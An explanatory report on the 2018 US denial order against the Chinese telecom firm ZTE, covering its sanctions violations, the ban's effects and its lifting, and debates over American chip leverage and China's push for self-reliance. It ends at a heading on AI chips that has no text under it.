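# The 2018 US export ban on ZTE: what it shows about American chip leverage and Chinese fears of dependence

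## What the United States did to ZTE, and how the ban ended

ZTE, China's second-largest maker of telecommunications equipment, nearly stopped operating in the spring of 2018 after the US government cut it off from American goods, software and technology. People still cite the case when they debate whether to keep AI chips from China. Some see it as proof that control over chips gives Washington power over Chinese firms, while others see it as the shock that made China decide to stop relying on American suppliers.

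### The Iran sales and the 2017 settlement

The case began as sanctions enforcement. For years ZTE supplied telephone networks in Iran with American equipment, in breach of the US trade embargo, and it also shipped telecommunications equipment to North Korea. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, pursued the case. Its rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), cover commercial goods, software and technology as well as "dual-use" items, which have both civil and military uses. The rules still apply to an item after it leaves the United States, so a Chinese company that buys an American server and resells it to Iran can break American law without doing anything on American soil.

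According to BIS's account in the government's official journal, the Federal Register (2018), ZTE's legal department drafted a memorandum in 2011 on evading the export controls, and the chief executive of the time approved it. ZTE then made contracts and sales worth hundreds of millions of dollars, for which it shipped routers, microprocessors and servers to Iran. It later told investigators that these shipments had stopped in March 2012. This was false, though the outside lawyers who passed on the claim did not know it. Early in 2016 ZTE set up a group of employees, the "Contract Data Induction Team", to destroy or sanitise records of its Iranian business after March 2012. Each member signed a secrecy agreement with a penalty of 1 million yuan (about $150,000) for disclosure.

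In March 2016 BIS put ZTE on the Entity List, which meant that exporters needed a licence to supply it. Within weeks BIS issued a temporary general licence and renewed it repeatedly while ZTE cooperated, so American suppliers kept selling to the company.

A year later ZTE settled. The U.S. Department of Justice announced in March 2017 that the company had agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to violate sanctions law, obstructing justice and making a false statement. The penalties came to $1.19 billion, which Fortune (2017) broke down as $661 million to Commerce, $430 million in criminal fines and forfeiture, and $101 million to the Treasury office that administers sanctions. BIS, part of Commerce, suspended $300 million of the $661 million, which left ZTE $892 million to pay in total.

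In the 2017 settlement, BIS also suspended a seven-year denial order, which turned out to matter far more than the money. A denial order forbids a named party to take part in transactions in anything subject to the EAR, and forbids others to supply that party with such items. The suspended order would have no effect unless ZTE broke the settlement during its seven-year probation, in which case BIS could activate it. The law firm Baker McKenzie noted at the time that ZTE had avoided a denial of export privileges, which would have kept it from buying American components.

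### The false statements about discipline

ZTE's breach of the settlement concerned employee discipline. In November 2016, while still under investigation, ZTE wrote to the US government about the discipline it was imposing on staff involved in the violations. In July 2017, while on probation, it wrote again to say it had disciplined nine named employees. The two letters covered 39 people. Some of the nine had signed the evasion memorandum, and three had belonged to the team that destroyed records.

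In February 2018 BIS asked for details, including each employee's position, pay and bonus. ZTE then admitted that it had never sent the letters of reprimand it had described in 2016. It sent them in March 2018. All but one of these employees had received their 2016 bonuses, although ZTE had told the government it would reduce some of them.

ZTE asked for time to investigate itself. It argued that it had no reason to risk another $300 million and a denial order that "would effectively destroy the Company" just to spare some employees a letter of reprimand and the loss of part of a bonus. Richard Majauskas, the acting assistant secretary of commerce who decided the matter, replied that ZTE had taken illogical risks throughout the investigation. He reasoned that if $892 million had not made the company truthful, another $300 million probably would not either. On 15 April 2018 he activated the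 denial order in full, to run until 13 March 2025.

ZTE told suppliers that the wider dispute between the two governments might have influenced the decision, according to a headline in The Express Tribune. Nothing in the order supports that, and ZTE had admitted the false statements weeks earlier. But BIS chose the heaviest penalty available. Under the 2017 settlement it could have collected the suspended fine alone or activated a shorter denial, and Majauskas wrote that he was acting within his discretion. The offence is well documented, but the motive for choosing that penalty is harder to establish from the order, which BIS wrote to justify its decision.

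### What the order forbade

One half of the order applied to ZTE's parent company, its subsidiary ZTE Kangxun and anyone acting for them. They could not take part "directly or indirectly" in any transaction involving a commodity, software or technology exported from the United States and subject to the EAR. Taking part included ordering, buying, receiving, using, selling, storing, forwarding, transporting, financing and negotiating, and ZTE was also barred from applying for a licence.

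The other half of the order applied to everyone else. No person, American or foreign, could export or re-export to ZTE any item subject to the EAR, or help it acquire one. This covered a distributor in Singapore holding American chips as well as a manufacturer in California. No one could install, maintain, repair, modify or test American-origin equipment that ZTE already owned. The same ban applied to ZTE's equipment of any other origin if the work used an item subject to the EAR.

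The April order was broad because it covered "any item subject to the Regulations", meaning the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). That phrase is a test of jurisdiction and has little to do with how sensitive an item is. In ordinary trade, export controls depend mainly on the item and its destination. Sensitive products appear on a control list and may need a licence for China. Other items under the regulations are classed as EAR99, and most of them can go to most Chinese buyers without a licence. A denial order ignores this distinction, so ZTE lost access to common off-the-shelf parts, such as standard connectors, as well as advanced processors. Foreign-made products could also fall under the ban if controlled American content made up more than a set share of their value. The legal alert *ZTE Export Privileges to Be Reinstated Under Terms of New Settlement Agreement* noted consequences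 around the world for network operators and people with ZTE phones.

An Entity List entry creates a licence requirement, and BIS can then decide, supplier by supplier or for all suppliers at once, how much trade to allow. A denial order instead starts from a general prohibition, to which BIS can make only narrow exceptions. On 2 July 2018, for example, it authorised a limited set of transactions for one month to keep existing ZTE networks and phones working.

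ZTE faced both an Entity List entry and a denial order within about two years, with very different effects. It spent most of 2016 on the Entity List with the temporary licence in force, and Fortune reported that without the fine it would have earned 3.8 billion yuan that year, 18 per cent more than the year before. The denial order stopped its main business in less than a month. The comparison is rough, and an Entity List entry can also be severe, because BIS can refuse every licence.

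### The damage

ZTE suspended trading in its shares on 17 April 2018. On 9 May it told the Hong Kong stock exchange that its major operating activities had ceased because of the order, but that it still had enough cash and was meeting its commercial obligations where the law allowed. ZTE could not simply buy its parts elsewhere, for reasons covered in the case for American leverage.

ZTE's shares resumed trading on 13 June, after the settlement, and fell by about two fifths in Hong Kong that day. The company made a net loss of about 7 billion yuan (roughly $1 billion) in 2018, compared with a profit of 4.6 billion yuan in 2017.

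The settlement penalty accounts for nearly all of that loss, which is often quoted as the cost of the ban. ZTE had to pay the US Treasury $1 billion in 2018, about 6.5 billion yuan at the exchange rates of the time. Revenue, a better measure of the interruption itself, fell by about a fifth, from 109 billion yuan to 86 billion. This was a heavy blow, though a smaller one than "effectively destroy" would suggest. ZTE had made that prediction about a seven-year ban, however, and the ban lasted 89 days.

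### How the ban ended

On 13 May, four days after ZTE's announcement, President Trump wrote on Twitter that he and President Xi Jinping were working together to get ZTE back into business quickly. He said that China had lost too many jobs and that he had instructed the Commerce Department to get it done. The next day he linked ZTE to the ongoing trade negotiations between the two governments and to his personal relationship with Xi. The Express Tribune reported in June that Trump's trade adviser, Peter Navarro, described the decision to lift the ban as a personal favour to the Chinese president.

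The U.S. Department of Commerce (2018) gave a different account in its statement on lifting the ban, presenting the settlement as a way to change ZTE's behaviour and set a new precedent for monitoring. The two explanations are compatible, because a president can decide to end a ban for diplomatic reasons and leave his officials to get the best terms they can. But the sequence suggests that the decision to let ZTE survive came before officials settled the terms.

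ZTE and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) signed the *Superseding Settlement Agreement* on 7 June, and BIS approved it by an order dated 8 June. The agreement raised ZTE's civil penalty to BIS from $661 million to $1.761 billion, including $361 million that ZTE had already paid in 2017. ZTE had to pay another $1 billion within 60 days and put $400 million in escrow at an American bank, where it would stay, suspended, for ten years. With the criminal and Treasury penalties from 2017, the total reached $2.29 billion, of which ZTE paid about $1.9 billion.

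ZTE also had 30 days to replace both boards of directors and dismiss every leader ranked senior vice president or above, along with any other executive responsible for the misconduct. It could not rehire those it dismissed.

BIS then chose a "special compliance coordinator", whom ZTE pays and cannot remove. The coordinator reports equally to the company's leadership and to BIS, has a staff of at least six, and has access to all personnel, records and facilities relevant to export compliance. ZTE already had an independent monitor under its 2017 guilty plea. It also agreed to let American officials carry out checks in China on where its American goods had gone, outside the usual understanding between the Commerce Department and China's Ministry of Commerce. It had to disclose any ownership by the Chinese government and hold two public symposia in China, at its own expense, on how to comply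 with American export law.

The settlement came in June and the ban ended in July, but accounts of the case often treat the two as one event. PubKGroup's *China's ZTE to Pay $1 Billion Fine in Settlement With U.S*, for example, described the June deal as ending a shutdown of nearly two months. The ban was still legally in force at that point. According to the law firm Akin Gump, BIS confirmed in answers to common questions published on 11 June that ZTE would remain on the Denied Persons List, the public list of parties under denial orders, until it had paid the fine and funded the escrow account.

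Meanwhile, the Senate tried to stop the deal. Senators of both parties thought the president had traded away a law-enforcement penalty against a company they regarded as a security risk. They amended the annual defence bill to restore the ban, and the Senate passed the bill by 85 votes to 10 on 18 June. The White House opposed the amendment. In July, negotiators reconciling the Senate and House bills dropped the amendment but kept a narrower measure that stops federal agencies from buying equipment made by ZTE and its larger rival Huawei. Trump signed that version in August.

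The ban had already ended on 13 July, when Majauskas signed the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Terminating Denial Order Issued on April 15, 2018* (2018), effective immediately, after ZTE had paid the $1 billion and met the escrow requirements.

### What remains in force

ZTE is still on probation under the 2018 settlement, which included a new suspended denial order and a ten-year probation that began on 8 June 2018. If BIS finds a breach before June 2028, it can take the $400 million in escrow and activate a ten-year denial starting on the date of the finding. The original ban would have expired in March 2025, so the deal that rescued ZTE also left it exposed to a cut-off for longer. A federal court had imposed a separate probation after ZTE's guilty plea, which a judge ended in March 2022, as Jaeger (2022) reported for *Compliance Week*.

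On 10 December 2025 Reuters reported, citing two unnamed sources, that ZTE might pay more than $1 billion to settle a Justice Department investigation under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which prohibits bribing foreign officials. The suspected bribes concern telecommunications contracts in South America and elsewhere. One source said that the Commerce Department was reviewing the same facts to see whether ZTE had violated the 2018 agreement, and Reuters noted that without a deal the suspended export ban could return. ZTE's Hong Kong shares fell by more than 12 per cent the next day. According to Caixin's *ZTE Faces Renewed U.S. Scrutiny Over Alleged Venezuela Bribery* (2025), ZTE confirmed that it was in talks with the Justice Department and said that its operations were normal.

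It is unclear whether bribery could trigger the order. The conditions of probation cover export-control law, record-keeping, audits, payment, and compliance with the 2017 plea and the Treasury settlement, but they do not list bribery. BIS would have a straightforward case if the same contracts involved an illegal export, or if ZTE had made false statements to it. BIS could also argue, less directly, that bribery breached the criminal sentence, since federal probation carries a duty to commit no further crimes and BIS made compliance with that sentence one of its own conditions. The timing would then matter a good deal, because one of the Reuters sources placed the last bribery-related act in 2018 and the BIS probation began only in June of that year. ZTE could respond, but it has given up any administrative appeal against a decision to activate the order, so the judgement would rest largely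 with BIS.

Neither side appears to have announced a charge or a settlement since. ZTE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), which its board approved in March 2026, reports no material litigation for the year and does not list the American case among its important proceedings. Washington has meanwhile tightened separate rules on which Chinese equipment Americans may buy, and *US widens China tech ban to include legacy Huawei, ZTE equipment* (Li, 2026) reported their extension to older ZTE products in June 2026. Those rules restrict ZTE's sales in the United States but do not affect its purchases. As of the Reuters report, ZTE was still buying from Qualcomm, Intel and AMD for its phones, servers and networking gear, and a revived denial order would forbid those purchases.

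## The case for reading the ban as proof of American leverage

ZTE had about 80,000 employees and customers across Europe and Asia, yet an order from one American agency stopped its main business within 24 days. Analysts who cite the case as proof of leverage start there. Leverage can mean harming a target by withholding supply, or obtaining something by threatening that harm or offering to end it. The ban is strong evidence that Washington could harm ZTE by withholding supply. It is much less clear whether Washington could use such harm to obtain something from Beijing, or how far either result applies to AI.

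### What analysts infer from the case

Jon Bateman made the argument most plainly in *U.S.-China Technological “Decoupling”* (2022), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Bateman wrote that the actions against ZTE, Huawei and the video app TikTok showed officials in Washington that they had "the power of life and death" over some Chinese technology firms, and that Beijing valued these companies enough to bargain over them.

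Bateman describes the ZTE ban as an Entity List designation, but BIS used a denial order. The difference matters because ZTE had kept trading during its earlier time on the Entity List. A policymaker who wanted to repeat the result of 2018 would therefore need another denial order, or an Entity List entry under which BIS refused the licences.

Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reached a similar conclusion in 2023. In *China's New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War*, he wrote that China's leaders knew after ZTE that even their strongest technology companies could be "strangled quickly and decisively". The United States could do this through its control of chokepoints, the technologies that China must import from a few foreign suppliers who could cut it off.

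The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, another think tank, saw the ban as a bargaining chip. Its *ZTE Sanctions* (2018), published the day after the Commerce Department announced the settlement, argued that the threat to ZTE would have been "a powerful chip to use" against Made in China 2025, Beijing's plan to replace imports with Chinese products in key industries.

Saif Khan (2020) gives a broader basis for American leverage in *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). He wrote that the United States and a few democratic allies are the "sole producers" of advanced chips and of many key inputs for making them, which gives them the option of using export controls to stop the technology from spreading. Khan and Flynn, in *Maintaining China’s Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*,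 add that exclusive control lets democracies aim restrictions at particular users and uses. This argument for denying China certain chips does not require a bargain with Beijing. Khan's 2020 brief never mentions ZTE, but other analysts use the company's case to show how much damage such a denial can do.

### How losing a minority of parts stopped the company

American parts made up a fairly small share of ZTE's products. Joel Ying, an analyst at the bank Nomura, put them at 10 to 15 per cent of production costs, according to The Star's *US ban risks leaving China rising tech star ZTE half dead* (2018). The Reuters report *U.S. ban on sales to China's ZTE opens fresh front* (Stecklow, Freifeld and Jiang, 2018) gave an estimate of 25 to 30 per cent of components, without specifying whether by number or value.

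If parts could stand in for one another, a company that lost 15 per cent of its supplies would lose about 15 per cent of its output. In electronics they mostly cannot. The parts of a product are complements, meaning that each is useful only together with the others, and the scarcest part sets the limit on production. If each unit needs a quantity *a* of a given part, and the factory has a quantity *x* of it, then

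output = the smallest value of *x/a* across all the parts.

When *x* is zero for any one part, output is zero, however much the factory has of everything else.

A base station (the equipment that connects phones to a network) might contain $1,000 worth of parts, of which $150 is American, in line with Ying's upper figure. Without the American parts, the factory is left with $850 worth of casings, power supplies and circuit boards that it cannot sell as a base station, so production stops entirely rather than falling by 15 per cent. On Ying's range, every dollar of parts that American suppliers withheld would idle roughly $7 to $10 of production. The Reuters estimate would change that ratio, but production would still stop as long as even one American part had no replacement.

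A complement can be free to the manufacturer. Google's Android operating system is free, but the ban probably covered Google's services, including the Play app store. Richard Windsor, an independent analyst quoted by Stecklow and colleagues, saw a risk that ZTE would lose its entire Android business outside China, because customers in most other countries would not buy an Android phone without Google Play.

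American leverage over ZTE depended partly on which American parts the company could replace. According to a Citic Securities report summarised in the South China Morning Post's *China’s 5G expansion plans threatened as ZTE is pinched*, ZTE's baseband chips, radio chips, storage systems and most of its optical components came from the United States. (Baseband chips encode and decode the radio signals of a phone or base station.) ZTE also bought 70 per cent of its smartphone chips from the American company Qualcomm, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication. Roger Sheng of the research firm Gartner thought that ZTE might find some non-essential components in Japan, South Korea or Taiwan, but that it depended on American suppliers for its best processors and its high-speed converters between analogue and digital signals.

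Gregory Allen goes further, arguing that ZTE had "no viable alternative" because international telecommunications standards specify many American semiconductor products. This probably overstates the case, and it is safer to say that ZTE had no alternative it could adopt before its parts ran out. Standards mostly define how equipment must behave, and a non-American chip can meet them. According to figures Khan cites, the share of Huawei phones with Qualcomm chips fell from 24 per cent to 8.6 per cent between 2018 and 2019, while the share with chips from MediaTek, a Taiwanese company, rose from 7.3 to 16.7 per cent. Huawei had time to make that change, but ZTE did not. A manufacturer that switches chips has to redesign the circuit board and rewrite the software that runs on it, and network operators then have to retest the product before they will install it. This can take many months.

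ZTE had very little time before its chips ran out. Asia Times (2018), relying on ZTE's annual report, estimated that the company had enough chips for about one month of production, or two months including its agents' supplies. Analysts at the Chinese brokerage CICC also estimated one to two months. On 10 May, the Los Angeles Times (2018) quoted Edison Lee of the brokerage Jefferies, who was not surprised that ZTE had exhausted its inventory.

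A shortage of parts may not fully explain the shutdown, however. The denial order barred ZTE from using or selling American items as well as buying them, so ZTE may have stopped work while it still had some parts. TechCentral's *ZTE losses from US ban at least $3bn* (2018) reported that the company had a plan, called "T0", to restart its idle factories within hours of a deal, which would be difficult without chips on hand. If ZTE did have chips it could not lawfully use, it shut down so quickly partly because of the law and its own decision to obey. A company with less to lose from further American penalties might have kept producing for longer.

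### What Washington obtained

Washington obtained money, new managers and American-chosen monitors from ZTE, which was nearly everything a company could give, but it did not obtain a change in Chinese technology policy. ITIF considered the fine and monitoring appropriate for an export-control offence, but judged that the administration had got "little or nothing" from Beijing for lifting the threat. Samm Sacks and Maria Krol Sinclair made much the same point in CSIS's *Beyond the Whiplash of the ZTE Deal*, and added that the deal damaged American credibility by confirming that sanctions were negotiable.

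Both commentaries mentioned a smaller possible gain. Qualcomm needed Chinese regulators to approve its $44 billion purchase of the Dutch chipmaker NXP, and Sacks and Sinclair thought a reprieve for ZTE would probably restart the review. Qualcomm abandoned the purchase in late July 2018, less than two weeks after the ban ended, because the regulators had not approved it.

Bateman argues that Trump "squandered" the leverage. The ZTE reprieve was part of wider trade talks that ended in the "Phase One" agreement. Bateman says Trump accepted fairly weak commitments on intellectual property and bargained instead for purchases of American farm goods and access to China's financial services market. Bateman thinks trading ZTE for structural reform made sense in theory, but that the president asked for the wrong things.

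Sacks and Sinclair doubt that asking for the right things would have helped. They argue that pressure from the United States alone will not change Beijing's technology policies, and they point to 2009, when the United States, Japan and Europe together persuaded China to suspend a rule requiring screening software on new computers.

The ZTE case cannot settle this disagreement, because Trump announced that he would help ZTE before officials had agreed any terms, so nobody learned what Beijing would have conceded. There is some reason to think it would not have conceded very much. Investors valued ZTE at about $20 billion just before the ban, and the company also mattered to Beijing because, by CICC's estimate, it held about 30 per cent of the Chinese market for telecommunications equipment. Even so, a government is unlikely to give up a national industrial strategy to rescue one company, particularly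 if the strategy is meant to prevent the next such crisis.

Bargaining also requires a ban that can be lifted. Washington could offer to lift its order against ZTE, and it lifted the order within three months. The AI chip restrictions it introduced in October 2022 had a different purpose. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* lists among their aims impairing Chinese work on AI and supercomputing by cutting off high-end chips. A government with that aim has little to offer in exchange for concessions, because lifting the restrictions would defeat their purpose. The Center for a New American Security's *Decoupling Wastes U.S. Leverage on China* (2023) objected to the 2022 rules partly for this reason, arguing that cutting off the chips gave up long-term leverage over Chinese AI.

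### The cost to American suppliers

ZTE's suppliers lost a customer. Acacia Communications, which made optical networking equipment, had earned just under a third of its 2017 revenue from ZTE, and its shares fell by 35 per cent when the ban became public. Shares in Oclaro, which got 18 per cent of its revenue from ZTE, fell by 14 per cent, and shares in Lumentum fell by 8.9 per cent.

Jeffrey Allen's *Do Targeted Trade Sanctions Against Chinese Technology Companies Affect US Firms?* (*Business and Politics*, 2021) measures this kind of loss more systematically. It is an event study, which compares a company's share return around an announcement with the return that its usual behaviour would predict. Sanctions on Chinese technology companies reduced their American suppliers' risk-adjusted returns by 2.2 percentage points, or about $220 million for a supplier worth $10 billion. Companies with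 closer ties to the sanctioned firms lost more, which makes it less likely that the result reflects general alarm about trade with China.

Share prices reflect investors' expectations, which can be wrong. Investors who sold Acacia in April 2018 could not know that the ban would last 89 days. But later research on business results also suggests that export restrictions hurt American suppliers. *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*, a 2025 study of companies that supply firms on the Entity List, found that the American suppliers' innovation and financial performance declined. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) argues that controls on chip sales to China reduce how much American chipmakers can spend on research.

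These costs look bearable for the ZTE ban alone. They fell heavily on a few small suppliers, while ZTE faced the loss of its whole business. A ban on a country puts far more trade at risk. According to Sacks and Sinclair, China bought $23 billion of American information and communications technology in 2017. Washington can threaten one customer more easily than a market of that size, which is one reason later controls have covered selected technologies and left most trade alone.

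### From one telecom company to a national AI industry

The October 2022 controls restricted advanced AI chips and chipmaking technology for all of China, while the ZTE order applied to one company but covered everything from processors to connectors. Under the 2022 rules, a Chinese AI developer can still buy ordinary electronics and use the AI chips it already owns.

That second point weakens the analogy considerably. ZTE used up chips as it worked, because each one left the factory inside a product. An AI developer keeps its chips and can run them for years. It can also train models with fewer chips, but more slowly. Training time is roughly the number of calculations required, divided by the number of chips multiplied by the useful speed of each. A training run that takes 60 days on 10,000 chips would take about 120 days on 5,000, or on 10,000 chips that are half as fast. In practice the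 penalty is larger, because slower chips need more electricity and more communication between machines, and the biggest runs may become impractical. Still, the harm comes as delay and expense, and an AI company is unlikely to announce after three weeks, as ZTE did, that its main activities have ceased.

By Gregory Allen's account, the Biden administration meant to hold the 2022 policy's performance limits constant so that China would fall further behind as the rest of the world advanced. Such a policy could succeed without shutting down a single Chinese company, and its success would be much harder to observe than ZTE's collapse.

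A national industry can also get around a ban in ways ZTE could not, such as by stockpiling before the restrictions begin. Huawei had been stockpiling American components for a year when BIS put it on the Entity List in 2019, and Gregory Allen reports that Chinese companies bought far more chips and chipmaking equipment than they needed at the time.

Smuggling is also easier when a ban covers a whole country. In spring 2018 every supplier knew ZTE's name, but a country has thousands of possible buyers and can set up more. Defense One (2024) described how two buyers based in Chicago asked a Californian manufacturer to leave the final destination off the export paperwork for a chipmaking machine. The machine was meant for a company in Chengdu under American sanctions. Investigators learned of the plan from a tip. Such cases show only that people try to smuggle, because successful smugglers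 do not appear in the record.

Computing power can also be rented. A Chinese developer can train a model over the internet on chips in another country's data centre, so no restricted chip enters China. To prevent this, Washington has to control who uses a data centre as well as what it buys. ZTE had no such option, because a base station has to contain its own chips.

Foreign suppliers are another difficulty. After the 2019 listing, some American chip companies kept supplying Huawei from factories abroad, and Huawei could still buy chips from foreign manufacturers such as TSMC in Taiwan. BIS closed this route in 2020 with a rule covering chips made anywhere with American equipment. The 2022 controls needed still more help from abroad, and the Netherlands and Japan announced related controls in March 2023. CSIS's *ZTE and Building America's Competitors* argued during the ZTE case that the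 United States had very few technological monopolies left and that foreign suppliers would offer ZTE substitutes where they could. Those suppliers did not replace American ones in time to keep ZTE running in the spring of 2018, but they would have far longer to do so under a ban that lasted years.

Defenders of the analogy can reply that the supply of AI chips is even more concentrated than the supply of telecom parts. ZTE's American components came from many companies, some of which had foreign competitors. Khan and Flynn wrote in 2020 that only firms in the United States, Taiwan and South Korea made state-of-the-art chips. CSET's *U.S. tightens chip export rules to China, hitting Nvidia and AMD* cites a finding that even the Chinese military relied on American technology and on production in Taiwan and South Korea for its AI chips. This is a good answer to the worry about foreign suppliers,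 because a handful of governments could cut off most of the supply, at least in the years this evidence describes. It does less to answer the other objections, because chips already in China keep working and a shortage of new ones slows a developer down more than it stops it.

The mechanism that worked against ZTE applies best to chip factories. A chip factory needs many kinds of specialised machine, and each is nearly useless without the others. In October 2018 BIS put Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese memory-chip maker, on the Entity List over alleged theft of trade secrets. The company had just built a $6 billion plant and was still installing its equipment. Staff from the American toolmaker Applied Materials left on the day of the announcement, and engineers from two other American firms and the Dutch company ASML soon followed. Khan suggests that ASML may have complied because its machines, which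 print circuit patterns onto silicon, had little value there without the American tools for the other steps. Fujian Jinhua halted operations in 2019.

Khan also describes a ban that failed. In 2015 BIS restricted sales to several Chinese supercomputing centres, which then could not get Intel processors for the Sunway TaihuLight supercomputer. They used a Chinese-designed chip instead, and TaihuLight was the most powerful in the world from 2016 to 2018. Unlike Fujian Jinhua, which had no Chinese replacement for the American tools, the centres had a domestic chip that was good enough for the job.

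## The case for reading the ban as China's wake-up call

In mid-2018 Li Guojie, a computer scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, wrote in an editorial that the "ZTE incident" had woken the whole nation. The editorial, *“中兴事件”给科技工作的启示* (2018) ("Lessons of the 'ZTE Incident' for Science and Technology"), appeared in the Chinese journal *Science and Technology Review*. Li thought the incident might become a turning point after which the country's scientists and engineers would devote themselves to advanced technology. It is fairly easy to show that the ban changed how people in China talked about foreign chips, but harder to show that it changed what the government and companies did, because the government had wanted to replace those chips for years.

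### The phrase 卡脖子

卡脖子 (*qia bozi*) means gripping someone by the neck. Translators use "chokepoint", "chokehold" or "stranglehold". Chinese writers use the term to describe, from the buyer's side, the dependence that American analysts call leverage.

Within days of the order, on 24 April 2018, Wang and Li (2018) wrote in the *China Youth Daily* that the ban had sounded an alarm for China's information technology industry. They noted that China had imported about $260 billion of integrated circuits in 2017, more than it spent on imported oil, and had exported only $67 billion. The headline of a companion article asked why Chinese chips were being "pinched by the neck".

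Mark Dallas, a political scientist, and three colleagues measured the change in more than 500,000 technology articles published by over 650 Chinese newspapers between 2005 and 2021. He described the results in testimony to a US congressional commission (Dallas 2022). The researchers counted five terms each month, including 卡脖子 and "self-reliance", and divided the count by the total number of words in that month's articles so that growth in news volume would not distort the trend. The terms' share of all words rose after the ZTE order in April 2018 and stayed high through the American measures against Huawei in 2019 and 2020. It rose much further after the pandemic began, even though the researchers had removed articles about COVID-19.

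The measure combines five terms, so it does not track 卡脖子 on its own. Most of the newspapers are state-run, so the rise may reflect what officials wanted readers to think as much as what people feared.

### The 35 technologies

The most detailed Chinese account of the problem came from *Science and Technology Daily*, a newspaper under the Ministry of Science and Technology. Between April and July 2018 it ran 35 articles, each on a technology that China had to import because it could not make enough of it or make it well enough. Several articles covered chips and chipmaking tools. Others covered jet-engine housings, gas turbines, bearing steel and the touch sensors used in robots. Many of the suppliers were Japanese or European.

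The opening article, on 19 April, was about photolithography machines, which the Dutch company ASML makes. According to CSET's *35 Key "Stranglehold" Technologies* (2021), a translation of a summary that China's Ministry of Education posted in 2020, China's best machine had a precision of 90 nanometres, about the level of a 2004 Pentium 4 processor, while foreign machines had reached about a dozen nanometres. He Rongming, who ran the leading Chinese maker of these machines, recalled an ASML engineer telling him that the Chinese could not copy one of its machines even with the blueprints.

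The next day's article was about ZTE. Its headline, a pun on the words for "chip" and "heart", both pronounced *xin*, called ZTE's chip trouble China's heart trouble. The reporters wrote that ZTE relied completely on American and British suppliers for high-speed optical and electronic chips. Chinese factories could mass-produce chips at 28 nanometres, two generations behind the 10 nanometres available abroad. Hu Weiwu, who was responsible for the Chinese-designed Loongson processors, told the newspaper that China could have coped if the embargo had come in 2023. Li Guojie was less hopeful. He told the reporters that money alone would not close the gap, and asked how Chinese chips could improve if nobody used them.

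An article of 17 May covered chip-design software. Three companies, Cadence, Synopsys and Mentor, took 70 per cent of its worldwide revenue. Xia Gang, chief engineer at a Chinese information security institute, feared a short ban on this software more than a long one. According to *Key Details of the 35 "Chokepoint" Technologies*, he expected Chinese users to wait out a short ban with pirated copies, whereas an embargo lasting decades would force China to "stand on its own feet". On that reasoning, the 89-day ban on ZTE was too short to change buyers' habits by itself.

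Ben Murphy, who analysed the series for CSET, found that Chinese companies had created much of the dependence themselves. Private and state-owned firms often put their brands and profits ahead of Beijing's industrial policy. They bought important components from trusted foreign suppliers because they doubted the quality of Chinese parts. Display makers, for instance, imported a coating material because doing so "saves trouble", even though China mined the best indium and tin for it. Big phone brands bought Japanese capacitors because every part in a batch performed the same.

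An older case shows why a technical breakthrough may not change this. In 2011 the science ministry began a project to make ballpoint pen tips in China. According to The Asymmetric, a newsletter on Chinese industry, a state-owned steelmaker succeeded after five years and 60 million yuan of public money. Chinese pen makers were reluctant to use the new tips, which did not work well with their Swiss machine tools or their Japanese and German ink. China reportedly still imports about 80 per cent of its ballpoints.

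If the ban was a wake-up call, purchasing managers arguably needed it most. Officials had long worried about imported technology, but they did not choose which parts companies bought.

### Allen's evidence for a turning point

Gregory Allen has made the fullest case that the ZTE ban changed Chinese strategy. In his CSIS report, he argues that the decisive moment for China's leaders was April 2018, well before the controls of October 2022. He relies on research into China's vulnerabilities, leaders' speeches, and changes in policy and conduct.

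Allen writes that the government "immediately began commissioning" studies of its weak points, and he cites the *Science and Technology Daily* series. The series is directly connected to the ban, since its article on chips names ZTE. But the newspaper's own reporters wrote it, and the first piece appeared only four days after the order, so it is better evidence of how quickly the official press took up the subject than of a government research programme. The editor-in-chief, Liu Yadong, also had his own argument to make within China. According to China Policy's *Don't believe the hype*, he thought Chinese science lagged much further behind than propaganda suggested, and he provoked a fierce debate by saying so. The Asymmetric mentions an emergency project on the "chokepoint problem" at the government's main science-funding body, which is closer to what Allen describes, though it links the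 project to the Huawei case as well as ZTE.

The speech that best supports Allen's argument came in late 2018, when Tan Tieniu, deputy secretary-general of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, lectured the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature. He said that the ban on ZTE "fully demonstrates" the importance of independent technology, and that to avoid "repeating this disaster", China should learn its lesson about importing electronic components, general-purpose chips and basic software.

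Xi Jinping was less explicit, and does not mention ZTE in any of the lines that Allen quotes. In a speech in late 2018 he said that advanced technology was becoming harder to get abroad, and that unilateralism and protectionism were "forcing us to travel the road of self-reliance". In September 2020 he told scientists that China faced many "stranglehold" problems, and compared solving them to building China's nuclear weapons. He had gone further that April, when he called for making international production chains more dependent on China, so that it could deter foreigners from cutting off supplies.

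That silence is not strong evidence against Allen, because Chinese leaders became much vaguer about industrial policy in public after Made in China 2025 alarmed foreign governments. State media removed the phrase "self-reliance" from the international editions of Xi's 2018 speech. Still, the silence means that the link between Xi's thinking and ZTE is inferred from timing.

The same is true of the changes in policy. The Big Fund, through which the central government invests in chip firms, started with $21 billion in 2014 and received another $35 billion in 2019. Local governments set up 15 chip funds of their own, worth a further $25 billion. In July 2020 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued Document No. 8, which exempted most chip companies from most import duties and profit taxes, in some sectors for up to ten years. It allowed for imports of chipmaking equipment but described them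 as temporary. Tai Ming Cheung, Barry Naughton and Eric Hagt, whom Allen cites, concluded that the central government had "essentially advocated unlimited support" for chip projects. Allen adds that subsidies now went first to removing chokepoints, even where other investments would have earned more.

These measures came one to two years after the ban, and Allen quotes nothing from them that refers to ZTE. A fund that began investing in 2014 would have needed new money at some point even without the ban. The change in the subsidies' purpose is better evidence than their size.

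Stockpiling fits the timing of the ban more closely. Huawei had been stockpiling for a year when BIS listed it in May 2019, so it must have started around the time of the ZTE ban. Chip executives told CSIS that they came to call Chinese customers' orders "non-market demand" because the customers were buying for strategic reasons.

### From telecom chips to AI

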